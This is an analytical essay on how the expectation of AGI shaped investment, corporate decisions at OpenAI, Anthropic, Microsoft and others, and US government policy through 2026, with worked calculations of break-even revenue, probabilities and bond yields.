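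A company can also spend heavily without expecting AGI soon. Suppose its directors think there is only a 10% chance of AGI within five years, but that building it first would be worth 30 times the cost. The expected return is three times the cost, so they invest, just as they would if they thought the chance was 60%. Fear that a rival might build it first could lead them to spend even more. An outsider who sees only the data centres can't tell which probability the directors had in mind.

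Spending affects when AGI might arrive because it buys chips. Forecasts that extrapolate compute, such as Cotra's and the AI Futures Project's, already include that effect, so adding the spending as a sign of confidence in AGI would count it twice.

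## How did AGI become a premise for investment?

AGI became something people could invest in because OpenAI ran short of money. The organisation started in 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and within three years its founders had concluded that this was far too little. Elon Musk, who had left the board in early 2018, emailed the others that December to say they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donors rarely give on that scale, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the non-profit would keep anything beyond that.

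With a cap that high, an investor who saw a 1% chance of reaching it would expect to break even on average. OpenAI was open about the risk, and its terms advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would have after AGI. Sam Altman said that year that OpenAI had no idea how it would make revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to do so. Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later.

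The scaling laws of 2020 gave investors a firmer basis for investing in AGI, but no evidence of what anyone would pay for a better model. ChatGPT provided that evidence in November 2022, and within two months Microsoft had agreed to invest more, reportedly $10 billion. By then Microsoft also had reasons to invest that didn't depend on AGI, since it could sell AI through its office software, search engine and cloud business.

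In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the trend lines to argue for investment. His essay series *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that companies would spend about $500 billion worldwide on AI in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027. He also started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the following summer, according to the Wall Street Journal. The fund bought shares in chip and power companies, among others. Such companies profit when AI developers build data centres, whether or not the result is AGI, so the fund's success supports the spending forecast but is little evidence for AGI by 2027. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting models of this kind increasingly shape investment in AI.

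### Announced, committed and spent

On 21 January 2025, Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Son told the audience that "AGI is coming very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), a critical essay, opens with this remark.

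The partners said they would deploy the first $100 billion immediately. Six months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the new company had not completed any data-centre deals. Meanwhile, OpenAI was signing its own contracts, and by September 2025 it was including them in Stargate's total, which it put at more than $400 billion over three years. The largest was an agreement to buy a reported $300 billion of computing from Oracle, at a time when OpenAI's annual revenue was below $20 billion. Oracle still had to borrow money, build data centres and buy chips before it could collect most of that sum.

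Even a signed contract may not be binding. Anthropic's prospectus includes payments of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for computing through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Industry totals can also count the same data centre twice, once when an AI company promises to rent it and again when a cloud company pays to build it.

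Capital expenditure (capex), the money companies put into long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, is a better guide to what they have actually spent. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Aschenbrenner's spending forecast has therefore held up well and was, if anything, too low for 2026.

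The next table compares this with earlier projects. The historical figures are mostly Aschenbrenner's, with the yearly averages worked out from his totals.

| Project | Spending | Share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | About $2 billion at the time | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Apollo programme (Moon landings) | About $26 billion at the time | 0.4% in its peak year |
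| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | Nearly $1 trillion in 2024 dollars | Roughly 1% a year |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | About 40% of one year's GDP in total | Roughly 4% a year |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 2.3% of US GDP |

The last row overstates AI spending in America, because the companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI. About a third of Amazon's capex in the third quarter, for example, went to parts of the business other than its cloud division. But the row also leaves out spending by Oracle, SpaceX and the AI developers themselves. The boom is clearly much larger than the two government programmes people often compare it with, and smaller, relative to the economy, than Britain's railway mania.

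### What investors read

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and went public in November. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's public benefit as the responsible development of "advanced AI", a term that is vaguer than AGI and easier to defend in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk section, however, warns shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of systems acting harmfully without human intervention, and of disasters so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover them. Companies have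 a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks the outcomes are. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%.

The filing's passages on strategy may be more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using Anthropic's models to improve their successors, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If this reading is right, shareholders are betting on a mild version of the intelligence-explosion argument, though the bet could pay off even if the models remain well short of AGI.

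OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders know the company's investment terms mainly from leaks and announcements. Hanna and Bender point out that a leaked agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is based on profit rather than capability, so it could include a chatbot with enough advertising revenue but exclude a far more capable system that is free. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that conditional. According to The Information, OpenAI could meet the condition either by going public or by reaching AGI, though AGI would be much harder to verify than a listing.

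SoftBank goes furthest in treating AGI as a premise for investment, and the beliefs of its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, clearly influence where its money goes. Son told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, and in 2025 that SoftBank aimed to become the leading platform provider for it within ten years. That October, SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion as it raised cash for OpenAI and other AI investments.

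The companies that spend the most give their investors more ordinary reasons. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence in their quarterly calls with analysts, and found no mentions for Amazon or Google in October 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked about customers instead. He expects the cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

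### Earning the money back

How much revenue would repay a year's spending? A lender who wants a return of r each year on an asset that lasts n years needs the same yearly payment as on a mortgage:

yearly payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The middle of the 2026 forecasts is $730 billion. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the other companies spend in the same proportions, the total comes to $475 billion for equipment and $255 billion for buildings. To recover that money with a 10% return, assuming the buildings last 20 years on average, the companies would need $109 billion a year from the equipment and $30 billion from the buildings. That is about $139 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running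 costs. If those costs take half of revenue, the companies need $278 billion of extra revenue every year.

The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Servers last | Share of revenue left after running costs | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 50% | $278 billion |
| 6 years | 30% | $463 billion |
| 3 years | 50% | $442 billion |
| 3 years | 30% | $736 billion |

Server life is the most disputed of these. A six-year-old chip may still work, but if new chips do the same job using far less electricity, nobody will pay much to rent the old one.

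All these figures are for a single year's spending. If the companies spent $730 billion every year for six years, the figure in the first row would grow to about $1.67 trillion in the sixth year. Ben Bajarin, an analyst Fried quotes, estimates that yearly spending on business software outside China is almost $1.5 trillion. Some of the money could come from better advertising or from cloud customers who don't use AI, but AI would probably have to take over a good deal of work that companies pay people to do.

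*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend $22 billion in a year, or 8% of the revenue in the first row. But Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, $441 billion (70%) of which it can't cancel. That $441 billion would pay for nearly twenty years of computing at the second-quarter rate, so Anthropic has committed to spending far more on computing than it does now.

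### A small chance of a very large prize

An investor who thinks ordinary revenue will fall short might still invest for the chance of AGI. The probability needed to break even is:

p = (cost − value of ordinary business) / value of the prize

The world's workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year. If AGI arrives in five years and does work worth 10% of that, and its owners keep a tenth of the value as profit, they would earn $600 billion a year. If those profits continued forever, they would be worth $6 trillion when they began and $3.7 trillion today, at a 10% discount rate.

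| Share of the world's paid work done by AGI | Value of the prize today | Break-even chance if ordinary business recovers nothing | Break-even chance if it recovers 70% of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.7 trillion | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | $18.6 trillion | 4% | 1.2% |

So a board could approve $730 billion of spending while believing AGI within five years was very unlikely, if it also expected decent returns from ordinary business.

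The argument is weaker than it looks in the table. One year's spending probably won't be enough to win the prize, and justifying five years of it would take about five times the probability. The argument also depends on how much the spending raises a company's own chance of winning, and that increase could be small if a rival would have built AGI anyway. Once AGI existed, competition might push prices down until customers got nearly all the benefit. A government might also be unwilling to leave such a powerful technology in private hands. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

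More seriously, the method can justify almost any investment, because anyone who finds the break-even chance too high can double the assumed payoff, and there is no data to contradict them. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so an investor who accepted Amodei's 10–25% chance of disaster and a similar chance of a huge profit might rationally buy the shares, even if everyone else would prefer that nobody took the risk.

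### Do bond markets expect AGI?

If investors as a whole expected AGI to transform the economy soon, long-term interest rates should be much higher. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People have little reason to save if they expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years, and those who expect to be richer also have good reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing both push interest rates up, so rates should rise whether investors expect AGI to bring great wealth or extinction.

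A standard equation in economics relates the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, to growth:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is consumption growth, and γ describes how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, a level often used to define transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found empirical support for this link, since countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates.

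American 30-year real yields were about 1.5% when the argument was first published and about 2.5% for much of 2025. Both figures are far below what a coming explosion in growth would imply. The one-percentage-point rise could have many other causes, including government borrowing.

The test detects confidence well, but it is poor at picking up small probabilities. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for thirty years or jumps to 30% after ten. Investors price the bond by averaging its value to them in the two cases, and in the second case a fixed payment is worth almost nothing to them because everybody is already rich. The same equation gives the yield as follows.

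| Chance of the jump in growth | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth would add about a third of a percentage point to bond yields, too little to distinguish from the market's normal movements. Yields are therefore strong evidence that most money isn't invested in the expectation of explosive growth within a decade or so, but almost no evidence against a smaller chance that would still justify building a data centre. They also don't show whether AGI itself is likely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will take decades to adopt AI, AGI could arrive in 2030 and growth might rise by only a percentage point or two.

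Because the level of bond yields is hard to interpret, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes instead. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term bonds, including inflation-protected government bonds, typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, whether extinction or boundless plenty, as less likely.

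This is the opposite of what should happen if investors were starting to expect AGI, but two years include a limited number of major releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Investors also react to how a model compares with their expectations, so yields could fall after AI improved if they had expected a better model. The study doesn't cover any 2026 models.

Share prices may be better evidence of what AI investors expect. For a buyer at Anthropic's $83 offer price to earn 10% a year for five years, with no dividends or new shares, the company must end up worth $2.4 trillion. If it then keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors pay 20 times profits, it needs revenue of about $480 billion a year, a third of Bajarin's figure for all business software. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year, so revenue would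 have to grow about sevenfold. That would be an extraordinary business, but a company could reach that size with models that failed every definition of AGI except perhaps the loosest. The shares opened 34% higher on the first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), which raises the required revenue by the same proportion.

### The bubble argument and the reply

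Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is well suited to sustaining speculation. Ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints, but the promise of AGI is vague enough to survive failures, as Heaven also argues. Venture capital worsens the speculation, because investors look for a few enormous winners and so reward founders who describe enormous markets. Hanna and Bender similarly see AGI as a cover for executives to collect billions.

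The history of OpenAI fits this account quite well up to 2022, but less well afterwards, because customers began to pay. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. In the second quarter it earned about twice what it spent on computing. It had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 the previous September. Most of those companies have no reason to pay for a theory of AGI, and presumably buy the software because it is useful now. Miller (2026) also reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*.

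Nvidia's results are often cited in the same way. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and data centres supplied about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But this revenue is largely the technology companies' own capex, so it shows that they are buying chips but not that the chips will earn back their cost.

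Some of the revenue elsewhere is circular too. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, rent computers to it and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The final customers can still be real, but a fall in demand would hit the same few companies several times over.

The more serious worry is timing, because many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and could leave next month, while its own obligations run for years. The four big spenders had a combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70%, and three of them had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases. The companies that laid telephone cables in the late 1990s were right that internet traffic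 would grow enormously, but many of them went bankrupt because it didn't grow fast enough to pay their debts.

Defenders of the boom can reply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have large, profitable businesses, which most of those telephone companies didn't. Microsoft also cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. And Fried reports that Anthropic accounts for less than 0.1% of costs at the Fortune 500 companies among its larger customers, so they could spend far more on it with little effect on their total costs.

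Ordinary demand seems enough to explain most of what companies have already spent, but it explains their commitments for later years less well, because repaying those takes revenue on the scale of the whole business-software industry. A director who approves them has to believe that AI will soon do a large share of the work people are now paid for, even if nobody mentions "superintelligence". The investment could still lose money if cheaper rivals also built AGI, and it could make a fortune without AGI, from software that never quite replaced an employee.

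## How does aiming at AGI shape what companies do?

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that selling a product was "the most obvious way to cover costs" but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. Willison (2026) reprints the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. This decision is easy to attribute to the pursuit of AGI, because an ordinary software company has no reason to regard products as a distraction. Later decisions are harder to attribute, because once customers began paying for AI, the steps towards AGI and the steps towards profit became largely the same.

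### General models and dropped projects

A company that wants AGI should prefer one general model to many specialised ones. OpenAI's stated goals fit this. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. None is specific to an industry or a type of customer. But general models also make commercial sense, since a company can train one model and sell it to law firms, programmers and students.

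The projects a company gives up are more revealing. In February 2024 OpenAI introduced Sora, a model that generates video, and called the ability to simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI". In March 2026 it announced that it would shut the Sora app, about six months after launching it. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, had already told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other productive work.

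Competition explains this better than the pursuit of AGI does. According to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, Simo reportedly called Anthropic's growing popularity a "wake-up call". OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). OpenAI changed course when a rival was winning its customers, and gave that as a reason, though it may also have decided that coding was a faster route to AGI than video.

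### Compute bought ahead of demand

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a $1.4 trillion computing plan (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). OpenAI would need 35 years to bring in that much revenue at its August 2026 rate. In March 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*.

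Demand had caught up with at least the early purchases, so a belief in AGI is not the only possible justification for buying so far ahead of demand. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power, for research and for customers, and Sora used a lot of it. A company with no interest in AGI would also build more if it were turning customers away. But it would probably be more careful about signing long contracts, so the length of the commitments is better evidence of a belief in AGI than their size.

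### An automated researcher by March 2028

Along with the computing plan, OpenAI announced two research targets, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it said it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

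Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments, though they had more chips. Fewer of them asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

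None of this directly measures whether the agents do an intern's job. Success rates on real research tasks are more direct evidence, and they generally rose between January and July. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

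The 2028 target has the same weakness, and its wording varies. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that by 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research. OpenAI could reach that point long before it had a true automated researcher.

Commercial competition also explains part of this priority. Coding agents are among the products businesses most want, and any company selling them would also give them to its own programmers. But OpenAI gives its researchers a great deal of computing that it could otherwise sell. Over 250 working days, the median researcher's $600 a day comes to $150,000, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Even this could be an ordinary investment in the next product, since drug companies also spend heavily on research before they have anything to sell. But Altman and Pachocki say they expect AI doing AI research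 to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they think OpenAI needs its help to make AI safe. Of the decisions considered here, this one depends most clearly on a forecast about AGI.

### Pay and secrecy

Companies have competed for AI researchers for as long as OpenAI has existed. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI when he helped found OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June 2025 Altman said Meta was offering members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's new laboratory that month, he told employees that superintelligence was "coming into sight".

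A company doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to pay this much. If it spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who finds a way to cut that by 1% is worth $100 million a year. A trading firm would make the same calculation. Belief in AGI may matter more to the researchers, some of whom would rather work on AGI than earn more elsewhere.

Secrecy is easier to trace to the pursuit of AGI, at least in its origins. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to fellow co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI had nothing to sell then, so he can't have been protecting a product. By March 2023 it had a product to sell, and in its GPT-4 technical report it cited both competition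 and safety as reasons for omitting the model's size and training methods. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI promises to keep publishing its progress on automated research while protecting "security and proprietary information".

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that pursuing AGI doesn't require secrecy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that keeping technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters and detailed accounts of how it trained them.

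### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. 虎嗅 describes this condition as a safeguard for OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Microsoft could profit freely from earlier systems, but AGI would be too important for one company to own. Musk said that OpenAI's whole for-profit arm was similarly supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out".

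The charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a profit threshold. According to documents The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

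The $100 billion threshold is arbitrary as a measure of intelligence, but it makes sense as a measure of repayment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from court disclosures that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion from its OpenAI investments, about seven times the $13 billion it had put in. With a threshold near that target, Microsoft would lose access to new technology only when OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors in full. The test still left room for argument, because the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

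The clause also gave each company a financial interest in a different AGI forecast. OpenAI would gain its independence if AGI came early, while Microsoft would keep its rights for longer if it came late. In 2025 their leaders' views matched those interests, though both sides may have been sincere. OODA Loop, summarising press reports, describes Altman and other OpenAI executives as believing they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, since OpenAI alone could decide.

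In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had been reached. They also made less of their partnership depend on such a declaration. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

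On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later, before the panel had to decide anything, Microsoft announced that the two companies had replaced the arrangement.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
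| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon is the most likely reason for the timing of the new terms. OpenAI accepted Amazon's investment and planned to use large numbers of its chips. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The new terms let OpenAI sell through Amazon immediately, without needing a panel's agreement.

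Verification of AGI by the panel would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI's leaders would have been giving up something valuable if they had been sure it would happen within a year or two. The trade suggests that they didn't want to depend on the panel's decision. It is only weak evidence about when they expected AGI, since they could have believed AGI was close and still doubted that a panel would agree. OpenAI also hadn't stopped writing AGI into contracts, since reaching it was reportedly one way to release the rest of Amazon's money.

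### New words for the goal

Executives were also dropping the term AGI while the lawyers were removing it from the contract. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects similar remarks from others. Dario Amodei said he had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated". Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce called it marketing "hypnosis".

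Companies that backed away from the term "AGI" neither lowered their aims nor cut their spending, which counts against Gizmodo's suspicion that they did so because language models can't reach AGI. Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he has described as a country of geniuses in a data centre and expected by late 2026 or early 2027. That is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 concerned "superintelligence" (Nusca, 2026), which is more demanding still. Nadella said that AGI as the contract defined it wouldn't arrive soon, but Microsoft still negotiated the right to build it.

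OpenAI did cut consumer projects and court businesses in this period, but it was responding to Anthropic. Its plans for computing and automated research continued under the new vocabulary. Some of the new terms are an improvement, since an automated researcher by March 2028 is easier to check than AGI with no date. "Personal AGI" is worse, because Altman and Pachocki use it for something everyone could have and use however they choose, which could describe a good chatbot. 赵, in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, notes that the two published their plan just after OpenAI announced its move towards a stock market listing, and reads the plan partly as public relations.

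### Should researchers aim at AGI at all?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that aiming at AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals. People who use the same word assume that they want the same thing, and Microsoft and OpenAI found that they did not. A vague goal also encourages bad science, because researchers who haven't said in advance what they are testing can present almost any result as progress.

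They also argue that the goal of AGI contains choices about what matters, even though it looks purely technical. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, gives no weight to unpaid care for a relative. Fields may adopt such goals through luck or financial incentives. The AI industry once invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while most researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's models.

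Their most useful idea is "generality debt", named after the technical debt that programmers build up when they postpone necessary work. Engineers who design a tool for reading X-rays have to decide who will use it and under what conditions, then test it under those conditions. A system meant for any task in any environment has no normal operating conditions, so its developers can put off those decisions, and somebody has to make them later with more work. AGI research also needs so much computing that a few companies end up setting the goals, and other disciplines and the people affected have little say.

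Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, with computing spread more evenly among those goals and more people involved in choosing them. They concede that they can't rule out the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues. But they think that people value AGI mainly as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it.

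A stronger defence is that aiming at generality has worked. Companies that set out to build general systems produced models that can translate, write software and prove theorems, tasks that each used to need their own research programme. Nobody could have listed all the uses in advance, and a funder who insisted on specific goals in 2018 might well have turned down the early language models.

Work on specific problems has produced major advances in AI, even at a company that aims at AGI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the main component of today's general models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. DeepMind has aimed at general intelligence since it was founded, but it built AlphaFold specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and that work won a share of a Nobel Prize. This history is good evidence for letting some groups pursue generality, but poor evidence for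 giving them most of the field's computing power. Researchers can also try to make systems more general without treating AGI as the end goal.

### Companies that put applications first

People often contrast American companies chasing AGI with Chinese companies building products to sell, with some truth. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and that models were worthless without applications. In early 2025 the start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models and turned to smaller ones and business uses. 虎嗅 observes that Chinese models have been catching up quickly although their makers had no part in defining AGI.

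But DeepSeek was aiming at AGI while Li was dismissing it, and in February 2025 Alibaba, which earns its money from online shopping and cloud computing, named AGI as its primary AI goal. A company can also put applications first without doubting AGI. 01.AI might have made the same choices as OpenAI if it had had as much money and as many chips. It changed direction largely because a start-up couldn't afford to keep up with the biggest companies' training runs, and American export controls made advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to get.

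America has application-first companies too. Salesforce sells AI agents that run largely on other companies' models, so Benioff can dismiss AGI as hypnosis and still profit from the race to build it. Such a company avoids the cost of training models and can switch to whichever one is best. But its suppliers can start selling directly to its customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with agents for office work.

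## How did AGI become a premise for government policy?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Later official documents have rarely named AGI so plainly, but several of their policies matter much more if AGI is near.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

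The proposal is the first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The commission defines AGI as systems that would be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is closer to superintelligence. The recommendation gives no date, probability or budget. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but only as a whole, and none of the six hearings behind it was specifically about AGI.

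Two commissioners gave their reasons in interviews. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", so the United States had to get there first. Jacob Helberg told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was not disinterested, since he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts.

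### Export controls and "dominance"

The United States began limiting chip sales to China before the recommendation. In October 2022 and 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, citing Chinese weapons and surveillance rather than AGI. But people who expect ever larger training runs to lead to AGI have another reason to support the controls, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to assemble enough compute.

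The value of the controls depends partly on when AGI arrives. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher told a House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but were unlikely to halt it, and that they had pushed China into its own "Manhattan Project-like program" to make chips. Nvidia supplied at least 90% of China's AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41% in 2025. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AGI arrives in 2028, but by 2040 China may have a strong chip industry that the controls helped to create.

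The official summary of the White House's *AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a different race, for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The summary doesn't mention AGI, and a country could win this race by selling ordinary software. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on a June 2026 executive order, emphasises cyber defence, critical infrastructure and American leadership, which would also be reasonable aims if AGI never came.

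### From "hoax" to Super Intelligence

President Trump's language about AI changed faster than his policies. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Fifteen days later he signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Technology executives signed a separate accord on their responsibilities to the public.

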